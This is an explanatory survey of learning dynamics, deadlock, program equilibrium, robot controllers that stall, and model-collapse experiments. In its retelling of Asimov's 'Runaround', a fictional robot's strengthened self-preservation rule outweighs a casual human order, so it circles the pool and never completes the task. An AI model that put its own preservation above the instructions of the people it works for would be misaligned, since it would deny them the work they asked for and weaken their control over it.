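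In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially, so long-range prediction fails. In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) found chaos in rock-paper-scissors, even in continuous time. Their players use a simple form of reinforcement learning, raising the probability of any action that scores more than their current average. A win scores 1 and a loss −1. A tie scores ε for one player and −ε for the other, so the game remains zero-sum.

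With ε = 0, the simulated paths were regular. The paper gives measurements for five starting points, of which three led to chaos with ε = 0.25 and four with ε = 0.5. In the most chaotic case at ε = 0.25, the gap between two neighbouring paths doubled about every 14 units of time. Regular and chaotic paths lie so close together that nobody can predict which kind a given starting point will produce.

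Sato and colleagues conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at the equilibrium or in chaos, because extrapolation gains nothing in either of those cases. If a player's learning instead follows a regular cycle, they reason, an opponent who can extrapolate will exploit it.

### When cycling is harmless

A standard reply to these results is that the cycles average out. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example from matching pennies, in which each agent counts how often the other has shown heads and tails and plays the best reply to those frequencies. After 20,000 rounds, each has shown heads 50.25 per cent of the time, close to the equilibrium frequency of 50 per cent. In the chaotic rock-paper-scissors games, too, the average payoff on every path equals the equilibrium payoff, though payoffs swing more widely along the way.

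This defence works if only the long-run average matters and no outsider is observing the agents to exploit them. The matching-pennies agents follow a fixed rule, so anyone who kept the same counts could predict their next move and win nearly every round. A developer who stops training and releases the latest version gets one point on the cycle, not the average. That is a concern for programs trained by playing against themselves, which may meet opponents unlike any in training. The path also matters when it affects people directly, as when competing algorithms set prices.

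Even the averages can fail to converge. Gidel and colleagues show that in the x·y game, the average settles at the equilibrium when players take turns but drifts ever further from it when they move simultaneously, because the spiral grows faster than averaging can smooth it.

The guarantee is also much weaker beyond two-player zero-sum games. No-regret play there leads, on average, to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player would have gained by committing to one fixed action throughout. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), this is equivalent to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games but is much less restrictive in other games.

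In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) construct games in which specially chosen no-regret algorithms play a strictly dominated action in every round, meaning one that is worse than some alternative whatever the others do. They also study traffic in which many drivers choose between two identical roads, and the delay on each road is the share of drivers using it, raised to the power p. An even split gives everyone a delay of (½)ᵖ. If all the drivers react strongly to yesterday's delays, they may all take one road today and the other tomorrow, and each then has a delay of 1. That is 2ᵖ times as long, or 16 times for p = 4. Each road still carries half the traffic on average, just as in an even split, so the average doesn't show the daily congestion.

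Piliouras and colleagues prove that standard learning rules can produce losses of this size, as well as chaos, when drivers respond strongly to the delays they experience. Small enough learning steps restore convergence, but they must be small enough for the worst possible congestion. As p or the number of drivers grows, drivers therefore have to become almost indifferent to delays.

Cycling can also be better for both players than equilibrium. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors each player loses 0.5 for a tie. In equilibrium, both choose at random and tie a third of the time, so each loses 0.167 per round on average. If the players instead take turns switching to the best reply, they play rock against paper, then scissors against paper, then scissors against rock, and so on, without ever tying. Each wins half the rounds and loses half, for an average of 0. In a zero-sum game the players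 cannot both gain in this way, because their payoffs always add up to the same total.

*Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) finds more generally that a mixed equilibrium is unstable under the learning rules studied there if some other combination of strategies would make every player better off. Learners therefore tend to leave the equilibria that are worst for them as a group, though they are not guaranteed to reach a better outcome.

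### Whether a better learning rule could always settle

The extragradient method settles in the x·y game, but in 2003 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled rule settles in every game. Under an uncoupled rule, a player may observe everyone's strategies but knows only their own payoffs. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) restates the argument, which uses a family of three-player games where a player's equilibrium strategy depends on a number in another player's payoffs. The player can't see this number, so when the other two play their equilibrium strategies, the player's rule must leave unchanged any strategy that might be the correct one. The rule therefore doesn't return a player who has drifted away to the correct strategy, and the equilibrium cannot be stable in the sense the theorem requires.

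*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) removed the restriction on what players know. Its theorem covers every continuous, deterministic rule that sets the players' next strategies from their current ones, without memory of earlier play. For any such rule, even one that uses everyone's payoffs, there is a game in which play from some starting points will cycle, end somewhere that is not a Nash equilibrium, or leave an equilibrium it had reached.

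In one variant of rock-paper-scissors, no learning rule can lead the players to equilibrium from every starting point. The game has infinitely many equilibria, which form a closed loop, while the space of all strategies has no holes. If every path led into the loop, the rule would continuously shrink a space without holes onto a ring. This is impossible without tearing the space, just as a rubber disc cannot be shrunk onto its own rim. The preprint *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) gives the full proof and extends it to approximate equilibria, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by switching strategies. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, that amount can be as large as about 0.09. The result for approximate equilibria still holds when the payoffs change slightly.

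The theorem applies only to a strict test, which treats all the equilibria as a single destination and requires play to stay there despite tiny disturbances. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that a trivial rule reaches an equilibrium in every game by picking one and moving straight to it. This rule fails the strict test in the game with the loop. For exact equilibria, games with such loops are rare, and in almost all other games some rules pass the test.

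The trivial rule requires someone to find the equilibrium first, and no efficient method for doing that is known. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if a rule always converged and each of its steps were quick to compute, there would also be a quick way to find equilibria, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely. Biggar and colleagues proved results of this kind for two families of rules but left the general conjecture open. On this view, suitable learning rules usually exist but are too hard to compute.

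The impossibility theorems also do not rule out rules with memory or randomness. Optimistic methods have memory because they use the previous gradient. According to *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025), players who keep such information can reach the equilibrium in the same game that Hart and Mas-Colell used, while knowing only their own payoffs. Some random rules reach approximate equilibria almost certainly.

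Most recent progress concerns zero-sum games, where the aim is for play itself to converge, not just its average. *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* (2026) shows that a rule from around 1950 makes play itself converge without the penalty terms that other methods need. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) studies players who see only the payoff of the action they took. After T rounds, their distance from equilibrium is roughly proportional to T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) states that the best possible speed is still not fully understood, even for the simplest zero-sum games.

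### Settling on a poor joint choice

Learners that do converge may converge on a suboptimal outcome, even if they all receive the same reward. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) illustrates this with the climbing game, in which two agents choose actions simultaneously and both receive the reward in the table.

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
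|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1: C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best joint choice is for both to play A. It is a Nash equilibrium, and so is B with B, which pays 7.

Independent learners ignore each other and keep a running estimate of the average reward for each of their own actions. At first both choose mostly at random, so Agent 1 averages −6.3 from A, −5.7 from B and 1.7 from C, and Agent 2 averages −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both come to prefer C, which gives a reward of 5 when they both play it. While Agent 2 keeps playing C, Agent 1 occasionally tries other actions, finds that B gives 6, and switches to it. Agent 2 then finds that B gives 7 against Agent 1's B and switches too.

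The climb ends there because an agent that tries A alone receives −30, which confirms its low estimate of A. If Agent 2 played only A and B, it would have to choose A more than 73 per cent of the time before A became Agent 1's best action. Each agent avoids A, and is right to, because the other avoids it. Claus and Boutilier prove that if the agents explore less over time in a suitable way, they will almost certainly settle on an equilibrium, but not necessarily the best one.

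Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that observe each other's actions and learn the value of every joint choice. These agents did little better than independent learners because, although they can learn that both choosing A yields a reward of 11, they still weigh each action by what they expect their partner to do.

In a related game, the agents receive 10 if both choose A or both choose C, 2 if both choose B, and a penalty k if one chooses A and the other C. All other combinations pay 0. Against a partner who chooses at random, A and C pay less on average than B when k is below −8. In the simulations, the agents found one of the best joint choices less often as the penalty grew.

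One remedy is for each agent to judge an action optimistically, by the best reward it could bring if the partner cooperated. In the climbing game, this leads both agents to A. But in the game with two equally good choices, purely optimistic agents did badly, because one might aim for A while the other aimed for C. Agents that combined optimism with their beliefs about the partner reached a best joint choice every time in a small experiment with k = −10.

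Optimistic agents can also overvalue a choice that only sometimes turns out well. Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2018), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider a climbing game in which the reward when both agents choose B is either 14 or 0, with equal probability. The average is still 7, but an agent that remembers only the best reward will prefer B to A, whose best reward is 11. They then built a larger version in which two simulated firefighters must choose their equipment before fighting a fire. Existing methods that play down bad results mostly found good joint choices when the agents could see each other while choosing, but settled on poor ones when each had to choose alone. Their new method, which ignores results outside the range each choice normally produces, consistently found the best joint choice in both settings.

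## Theory of deadlock and of conflict between objectives

The two agents in the climbing game stay at a poor joint choice because neither gains by moving alone, whereas agents in a deadlock cannot move at all. A single controller with two objectives can get stuck similarly if their effects on it cancel out. Theorists have proved when such standstills occur and which changes prevent them.

### The four conditions

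Coffman and colleagues list four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to occur, so removing any one of them prevents it.

| Condition | At the dining table | How to remove it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | Two philosophers cannot use the same fork at once | Let the parties share | Impossible for some resources, such as a file that one task is changing |
| Holding while waiting | Each keeps the left fork while waiting for the right one | Make each party request everything at once | Resources may sit unused for long periods |
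| No preemption | Nobody may take a fork from someone's hand | Make a party that meets a refusal release what it holds | Practical only if the party can easily save its work and resume |
| Circular wait | Each waits for the neighbour on the right | Number the resources and take them in ascending order | A party may have to take a resource long before it needs it |

Numbering works for the following reason. Suppose each party may request only resources with higher numbers than any it already holds, and suppose a circle of waiting parties forms anyway. The first party holds resource a₁ and waits for a₂, the second holds a₂ and waits for a₃, and so on, until the last holds aₖ and waits for a₁. The rule then requires

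a₁ < a₂ < … < aₖ < a₁

so a₁ would have to be less than itself. This is impossible, so no such circle can form.

The forks on the dining table are numbered 1 to 5 in order, and each philosopher picks up the lower-numbered of the two nearest forks first. For four of the philosophers that fork is on the left, but for the one between forks 5 and 1 it is on the right. If all five become hungry at once, two of them reach for fork 1, and nobody reaches for fork 5 first. A philosopher who already holds one fork can then take fork 5 and eat.

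The proof covers only the resources on the list and the parties that obey the rule. In IBM's OS/360 operating system, the component that started each step of a job acquired storage, devices and data in a fixed order. Coffman and colleagues point out that once programs were running, they could still request other resources in any order, which could create a circular wait.

When a resource has several identical copies, tasks can wait for each other in a circle without being deadlocked. Suppose a computer has two tape drives and one printer. Task 1 holds a drive and waits for the printer, task 2 holds the printer and waits for a drive, and task 3 holds the other drive and needs nothing more. Tasks 1 and 2 form a circle, but task 2 will get its drive when task 3 finishes. Coffman and colleagues describe a test for deadlock in such cases. It looks for a task whose requests the free resources could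 satisfy, assumes that the task finishes and returns everything it holds, and repeats until it finds no more such tasks. Any tasks left over are deadlocked. The operating system can then abort them one at a time until the rest can continue, but the aborted tasks lose their work.

### Identical philosophers and a coin

Numbering the forks makes one philosopher behave differently from the others. In *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, Lehmann and Rabin (1981) proved that some such difference is necessary without random choices. If all the philosophers follow the same deterministic program, start in the same state, have no referee, and share information only with their two neighbours, the program cannot rule out deadlock.

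To see why, suppose the philosophers take turns around the table, each performing one small action per round. They all start a round in the same state, so they all do the same thing on the same side, such as picking up the left fork. Each acts on a different fork, so no action affects what the next philosopher finds, and all five end the round in the same state. If one were eating, all five would be, which would require ten forks when there are only five.

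In Lehmann and Rabin's solution, a hungry philosopher tosses a coin to choose a side, waits until the fork on that side is free, and picks it up. If the other fork is free too, the philosopher takes it and eats. Otherwise the philosopher puts the first fork down and tosses again. When all five toss and reach at the same moment, nobody eats only if all five tosses agree, which happens with probability 1/16. The probability of five such failures in a row is about one in a million.

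The philosophers may act at different speeds, so Lehmann and Rabin allow an adversary to decide who acts next. The adversary knows every past toss but no future ones, and must keep giving everyone turns. Even then, the probability of deadlock is zero. The proof uses pairs of neighbours whose latest tosses send each to the outer fork first, leaving the fork between them for whoever is ready sooner. In a deadlock, such pairs would keep appearing forever, and each time one of the two would have at least an even chance of eating soon. The probability that nobody ever eats is therefore zero. Lehmann and Rabin call this proof "hopefully correct" and say that several incorrect ones preceded it.

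The first program guarantees that some philosopher eats, but an adversary can starve all the others with probability 1. Lehmann and Rabin prevent this with a second program, in which philosophers signal when they are hungry and each pair of neighbours records who ate last. A philosopher who has eaten since a hungry neighbour's last meal may not pick up the fork they share.

Randomness also makes the waiting time uncertain. *Randomised Dining Philosophers*, a case study for PRISM, a tool that checks probabilistic systems, gives a bound that Lynch, Saias and Segala proved for the first program. If no hungry philosopher waits more than one time unit for a turn, somebody eats within 13 units with a probability of at least 1/8. Repeating this argument guarantees a meal with 99 per cent probability after 35 such periods, or 455 units. This is a worst-case figure, and ordinary waits may be much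 shorter.

### Programs that simulate each other

Two programs can block each other without sharing any resource if each must determine the other's choice before making its own. Game theorists study this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each of two players submits a program, and each program can read the other's source code before choosing to cooperate or defect. Both players earn 3 if both programs cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, its player earns 4 and the other earns 0.

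A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can achieve mutual cooperation, but an extra space in the code is enough to break it, as the researcher Caspar Oesterheld explains in an interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. A more natural approach is to run the other program and copy its choice. But if both programs do this, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on in an infinite regress, as Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) note in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. The dependence is circular, as in the dining philosophers problem, but the programs keep computing, so this is a livelock.

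Randomness can keep two programs from simulating each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's choice. Each simulation has a probability ε of ending the chain, so the regress stops with probability 1.

The program also gives its opponent a reason to cooperate. If the opponent cooperates with probability q, the program cooperates with probability p = ε + (1 − ε)·q. With the payoffs above, the opponent earns 3 whenever the program cooperates, plus 1 whenever the opponent itself defects. Its average payoff is therefore

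3p + (1 − q) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)·q

If ε is below 2/3, this payoff increases with q, so full cooperation is the best reply. With ε = 0.05, an opponent that always defects earns 1.15, and one that always cooperates earns 3.

When two such programs meet, they run an average of (1 − ε)/ε nested simulations, which is 19 for ε = 0.05 and 99 for ε = 0.01. A larger ε saves computing time but lets defectors exploit the program more often.

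Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, explain why the method fails with three players. If each program simulates both of the others, every simulation starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average. With ε = 0.05 this is 1.9, so the tenth level alone would contain about 600 simulations. They solve this with a shared list of random numbers, from which every program reads how many levels of simulation remain. Each program removes numbers from the front of the list before passing it on, so the programs it simulates have fewer levels remaining and the process ends. This works for any number of players but requires a source of randomness that they all share.

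The programs can also avoid this problem if each looks for a proof about the other instead of running it. Barasz and colleagues study FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate despite the apparent circularity because of Löb's theorem, which states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

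Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P is provable, then each FairBot can prove that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true. The formal system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P. Both programs find the proof and cooperate. Mutual defection would also have been consistent, but the programs reach mutual cooperation because they search for proofs of cooperation. If they searched for proofs of defection and defected on finding one, then by the same argument both would defect.

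No algorithm can decide in general whether a statement is provable, so a real program must limit its search. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld cites a 2019 proof by Andrew Critch that the result still holds if both programs search through long enough proofs. A harder problem, as Cooper and colleagues point out, is that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about an opponent that is a large neural network. Simulating such an opponent requires only the ability to run it.

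The two methods are compatible. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proves that FairBot and the program that cooperates outright with a small probability cooperate with each other. Otherwise, that program copies FairBot, so it is certain to cooperate if FairBot does, and Löb's theorem applies as before.

### A robot between two rules

A single agent can also get stuck between two objectives. In the short story *Runaround* (Asimov, 1942), two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool. Robots in the story must obey orders, and must protect themselves when this does not conflict with an order, but the strength of each rule can vary. The engineers gave the order casually, so it has a weak effect, while the manufacturer had strengthened self-preservation because the robot was expensive. Gas near the pool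 corrodes iron, and the danger increases as Speedy gets closer. The engineers find the robot running in circles around the pool.

Suppose the order pulls Speedy toward the pool with a constant strength c, and the danger pushes it away with strength r/x², where x is the distance from the pool. The two cancel when r/x² = c, so the balance point is

x* = √(r/c)

With c = 1 and r = 4, this is a distance of 2.

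| Distance | Push away | Pull toward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | moves out |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | balance |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | moves in |

The balance is an attractor because Speedy moves back toward it from either side. It fixes only Speedy's distance from the pool, so the balance points form a circle around the pool, and nothing opposes movement along that circle.

The engineers first try to dislodge Speedy by throwing chemicals that release more gas. This raises the danger r, and quadrupling r doubles the distance x*. Speedy backs away and returns when the gas disperses. A more urgent order would raise c and bring the robot closer. No finite c makes x* zero, but Speedy only needs to get within reach of the pool. If Speedy's arm could reach 0.5 units, c would have to exceed r/0.5² = 16. One engineer finally breaks the deadlock by walking into deadly sunlight, which triggers a rule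 that outranks the other two and requires Speedy to save him.

### Stuck behind an obstacle

The same problem occurs in robots steered by artificial potential fields. The controller assigns a height to every position, with the target at the bottom of a bowl and a hill around each obstacle, and steers the robot downhill. Adding the bowl and hills together can create low points away from the target, and the robot stops if it reaches one. According to *Navigation of a Quadratic Potential with Ellipsoidal Obstacles* (2019), these low points tend to appear near wide obstacles.

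More recent controllers treat safety as an absolute constraint. At every moment, they choose the smallest control action that moves the robot toward its goal without letting it enter a forbidden region, and they give up progress when it conflicts with safety. One function measures distance from the goal, and a control barrier function defines the safe region. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) proved in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* that such controllers can have attractors at the edge of an obstacle, even when the obstacle is a disc.

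In their example, the goal is at (0, 0), and the controller tries to reduce

V = ½·(6x² + y²)

The obstacle is a disc of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3). At its top, the point (0, 4.5), the goal is straight down and the disc blocks the way. Suppose the robot moves a small distance s sideways along the rim. The term in x raises V by 3s². The rim also drops by about s²/(2 × 1.5) = s²/3, which lowers V by about 1.5s² because V changes by 4.5 per unit of height there. Overall, V rises by about 1.5s², so the controller steers the robot back to the top.

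If the 6 were a 1, the sideways step would add only ½s² and V would fall by s², so the robot would slide around the disc. The threshold is 3, which is the ratio of the robot's distance from the goal to the disc's radius. In simulations of the original example, even a robot that started at (4, 4), well away from the disc, ended up at the top of it.

*Navigation Functions for Convex Potentials in a Space with Convex Obstacles* (Paternain, Koditschek and Ribeiro, 2016) reaches similar conclusions for artificial potentials. These work if either the bowl-shaped potential around the target is not much steeper in one direction than in another and the obstacles are not too flat, or the target is not close to an obstacle. Designers can also use a navigation function, a potential whose only low point is the target. Its other balance points are saddles, which the robot leaves if it deviates slightly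 in the right direction. But *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) notes that navigation functions require tuning parameters whose correct values are not known in advance.

In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) study filters that leave an existing controller alone unless it is about to do something unsafe. They show that unwanted balance points occur only at the edge of the safe region, where the filter's correction exactly cancels the original motion. These points are in the same places for a broad class of barrier functions that describe the same region, so redefining the barrier within that class does not remove them.

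Mestres and colleagues also count these points for robots that move in a plane. If the forbidden region is bounded and the balance points are isolated, there are 2l − 1 of them for some positive whole number l, and l are saddles. In the disc example, if the original controller simply moves downhill on V, there is an attractor at the top and a saddle about 66 degrees to either side, so l = 2. A filter around one obstacle therefore always creates at least one point where the robot could stop. If the only such point is a saddle, almost every path avoids it. But Mestres and colleagues also give an example of an irregular obstacle where an attractor remains whatever controller the designer chooses to reach the goal.

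To prevent deadlock, Reis and colleagues rotate the function V as the robot approaches an obstacle, so that the directions of goal and obstacle never line up. They prove that this removes all balance points at the edge of a convex barrier if the robot can move freely in every direction. In their simulations, every path reached the goal. However, the controller is more complex because it must keep track of the rotation and satisfy a third constraint.

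### Losses that cancel in training

Training a model on two objectives usually means adding their losses. The gradient of each loss shows how to change the weights to reduce that loss, and training stops making progress where the two gradients are equal and opposite.

Suppose a language model is trained to answer some requests and refuse others, but cannot tell the two kinds apart. It then has the same probability p of answering either kind. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, each request it should answer contributes −ln p and each request it should refuse contributes −ln(1 − p). If a share s of the examples call for an answer, the derivatives of the two terms in the average loss are −s/p and (1 − s)/(1 − p), which cancel at p = s. With equal shares, the model responds wrongly to half of the requests of each kind.

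Giving the answers nine times as much weight changes p to 0.9, so the model also answers 90 per cent of the requests it should refuse. The new weighting only moves the balance point, as the gas does in *Runaround*. Better optimisation would not help either, because the balance point is already the lowest point of the combined loss. In the disc example, by contrast, a point that satisfies both objectives exists, but the robot fails to reach it.

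Giving the model a way to tell the requests apart lets it use a separate probability for each kind, so both losses can approach zero. Another option is to remove from each gradient the part that opposes the other. This can reduce interference when the gradients partly conflict, but if they are exactly opposite, nothing remains after the removal.

### Decisions that take too long

A balance point can cause delay even if it is not an attractor. The traditional example is Buridan's ass, which starves halfway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Lamport (1984) generalizes this in *Buridan's Principle*, arguing that a choice between discrete outcomes cannot be guaranteed within any fixed time if it depends on a continuously varying input.

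The bales are at positions 0 and 1, and A(x) is the position, after some fixed time t, of an ass that starts at x. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so A(0) = 0 and A(1) = 1. If A(x) varies continuously with x, it must take every value between 0 and 1. Some starting points therefore leave the ass between the bales at time t, however large t is.

The range of such starting points can shrink quickly. Suppose the bales are one unit apart and the ass moves away from the midpoint at a speed of k times its distance from that point. An initial distance d then grows to d·eᵏᵗ, and the ass reaches a bale when this equals ½. If all starting points are equally likely, the share of asses still undecided at time t is e⁻ᵏᵗ. With k = 1 per second, this is one in 22,000 after ten seconds and one in 485 million after twenty. The ass therefore lingers only if it starts very close to the middle, whereas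 the robot Speedy is drawn to its balance point from every side.

Lamport argues that a default, such as going left when undecided, would not solve the ass's problem, because the ass would first have to decide whether it was undecided, and that decision also depends on a continuous input. Random vibrations would not reliably solve it either. They prevent anyone from deliberately keeping the ass balanced, but if its starting point is random, they are as likely to push it toward the midpoint as away from it.

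Computer engineers encountered the problem in processors that receive signals from devices at arbitrary moments. The processor must decide whether a signal came before or after its check. If the signal arrives at almost the same time as the check, a wire that should carry 0 or 5 volts may carry 2.5, which some circuits read as 0 and others as 1. Lamport writes that some early computers probably failed once or twice a week for this reason. Engineers now allow extra time for the decision, for example by acting on the signal a few instructions later. The probability of failure falls exponentially with the time allowed, so a short delay makes it negligible.

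The principle assumes that physical systems behave continuously, which no experiment of finite precision can confirm. In *On the Glitch Phenomenon*, Lamport and Palais (2017) give a rigorous version and define continuity for a device whose inputs and outputs change over time. The principle also affects remedies for deadlock. Lehmann and Rabin assume that two philosophers never access the same fork at exactly the same moment, or that the hardware resolves the conflict if they do. The principle applies to deciding who came first, so their guarantee relies on hardware with a tiny but nonzero chance of failure.

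### Rankings, margins and time limits

Ranking the parties prevents circular waiting, but ranking objectives does not always prevent a standstill. In the disc example, safety has absolute priority over the goal, and the robot still stops. The ranking determines which objective is sacrificed but does not provide a path around the obstacle. Under such a ranking, no gain in the lower objective, however large, can justify even a small loss in the higher one.

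Hysteresis means keeping the current choice until an alternative is better by some margin. Suppose a robot halfway between two charging stations always heads for the one that seems closer. Small measurement errors could make it turn back repeatedly. If it switches only when the other station seems at least 3 metres closer, errors of a few centimetres no longer cause this, but it may travel up to about 3 metres further than necessary. Buridan's principle still applies, because the robot must decide whether the difference has reached 3 metres. Hysteresis would not free Speedy either. If Speedy advanced until the danger reached one level and retreated until the danger fell to a lower one, it would move back and forth between two distances from the pool without reaching it.

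Random movements can free a robot from a shallow trap, but the chance of escape falls rapidly as the trap gets deeper. If each step uphill has a probability of 1 in 10, five in a row have a probability of 1 in 100,000. The movements also continue when the robot is not stuck, which wastes energy and makes its path less predictable.

A time limit ends a wait without anyone knowing its cause. However, a party waiting for an answer often cannot tell whether the other is stuck or just slow. A short limit discards work that was about to finish, and a long one wastes time in every real deadlock. Identical limits also preserve the symmetry that caused the deadlock. If five philosophers each pick up their left fork, put it down after ten seconds and try again after the same pause, all five will hold their left forks again. Pauses of random length break the symmetry, but then nobody can predict how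 long a philosopher will wait to eat.

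## Experiments with models trained on their own output or judgement

Researchers can run a retraining loop in the laboratory for several generations and change one part at a time. In the experiments below, a model supplies its own training data, rewards or opponents.

### Text that replaces text

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known experiment in 2024 as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They further trained OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million weights, on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote continuations of passages from those articles, and the next generation was trained only on these continuations. Perplexity expresses a model's uncertainty about the next word as a number of equally likely choices. On real text, it rose from about 20 to 28 over the generations. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval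 church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When a tenth of the original text stayed in every training set, the damage was minor.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared discarding old data with keeping it. In each generation, they trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on simple children's stories. Each model then wrote as many stories as there were in the original collection. When they replaced the old stories with the new ones, the loss on held-out original stories rose from generation to generation. One tenth-generation story included the sentence "When she finished eating it, she tasted it all up." When they added the new stories to the old ones, the loss stayed level or fell.

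The models that kept old data also had more data, which might have explained the difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore ran a third version, in which each fully synthetic training set replaced the previous one but the sets grew at the same rate as the accumulated pool. Performance still declined, though more slowly, so the amount of data alone does not explain the benefit. Human authorship does not explain it either, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories.

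The results were less clear-cut for images. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a series of image generators, starting with photographs of celebrities. When each generator's output replaced the earlier training data, the later generators produced little more than a single face. When the output was added to the earlier data instead, faces stayed varied in major respects such as gender, but glasses and other accessories disappeared and the error kept rising slowly.

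### What counts as collapse

For *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term. Some define collapse as a rise in the loss on real data, which may be slight, catastrophic or unlimited. Others define it by changes in content, such as variety vanishing, rare cases disappearing or the model inventing cases that never occur in reality. Another defines it as additional data becoming less useful.

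Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same result counts as collapse. In an early version of the OPT-125m experiment, perplexity rose and then levelled off at 12.5 to 50 per cent above that of the first model. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this is not runaway loss. Shumailov's team called it collapse because later models produced text that the original model would never have produced. Researchers also disagreed about a face-image generator whose error doubled by the fifth generation and then stayed level. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the plateau as evidence against collapse.

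*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* objects to defining collapse by the average over many runs, because a developer can afford only one. It proposes defining collapse as occurring when a single run is almost certain to end at least some fixed distance from the truth, no matter how large the samples in each round are.

Schaeffer and colleagues also consider the replacement scenario unrealistic, because existing text stays on the internet after a model is trained. Real and synthetic text accumulate together, and developers filter what they collect. Under these conditions, the group expects some rare content to disappear but no runaway loss. Schaeffer and one other author also worked on the accumulation experiments, so their assessment of those experiments is not independent.

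If each generation copies D items at random from the previous one, starting with N equally common kinds, the number of generations until only one kind remains is proportional to D·ln N. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that, with the amount of text now available, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. Rare items vanish much sooner. An item that makes up one in D of the current data has a probability of (1 − 1/D)ᴰ, or about 37 per cent, of being absent from the next generation, and once lost it cannot return without outside data.

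In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) describe collapse as generally irreversible and write that even a small share of synthetic data can cause it. The accumulation experiments do not support claims this general. A developer who still has the original data can also recover by training a new model on it.

### Rare content that keeps its share

A category can keep its share of the output while its typical members disappear. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) showed this in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, using small greyscale images of clothing, 80 per cent T-shirts and 20 per cent bags. Each generator trained on 128 images, a mixture of fresh real ones and its predecessor's output. In some runs, the researchers added random noise to the compressed codes used to make the synthetic images. A separate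 classifier identified the bags, and the "core" was roughly the more typical half of them.

With 72 real images per round and added noise, the share of the output that the classifier labelled as bags had not declined after six rounds and was still more than a fifth. But the core had shrunk to 57 per cent of its original share, compared with 82 per cent without noise. The noise made typical bags less typical, but it also turned some T-shirts into images that the classifier took for bags.

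Zhang and colleagues repeated the process many times and counted how often the core fell below half its original share.

| Real images per round, out of 128 | Noise added | Runs that lost over half the core |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | no | 42% |
| 72 | no | 9% |
| 72 | yes | 35% |
| 112 | yes | 8% |

In the third row, more than half the training images were real, and over a third of the runs still failed. The experiment covers only one pair of categories, with tiny training sets and deliberately added noise. But it shows that the same share of real data can be adequate under one procedure and inadequate under another.

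### Reused sampling noise

Some laboratory collapses may be much faster than theory predicts because of how the software draws random numbers. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) studied vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. To choose the next token (a word or part of a word), vLLM draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary, divides each token's probability by its number, and picks the token with the largest result. This method selects each token with exactly its assigned probability.

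A seed is a starting value that makes a sequence of random numbers repeatable. If a user gives one seed to a whole batch of prompts, every text in the batch gets the same random numbers at the same step. A token with a low number at step 75 has an advantage at that step in every text. If the next generation uses the same seed, that token has the same advantage again, and training has made it more probable.

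In a simplified model by Liu and Han, a token with probability p and random number x appears in a share of the texts equal to

exp(−x·(1 − p)/p)

For p = 0.1 and x = 0.1, this is 41 per cent. If retraining raises the token's probability to 41 per cent and the random number x stays the same, the probability rises to 86 per cent in the next generation and then to 98 per cent. If x is above 0.256, the probability falls instead. With new random numbers in each generation, the gains and losses average out.

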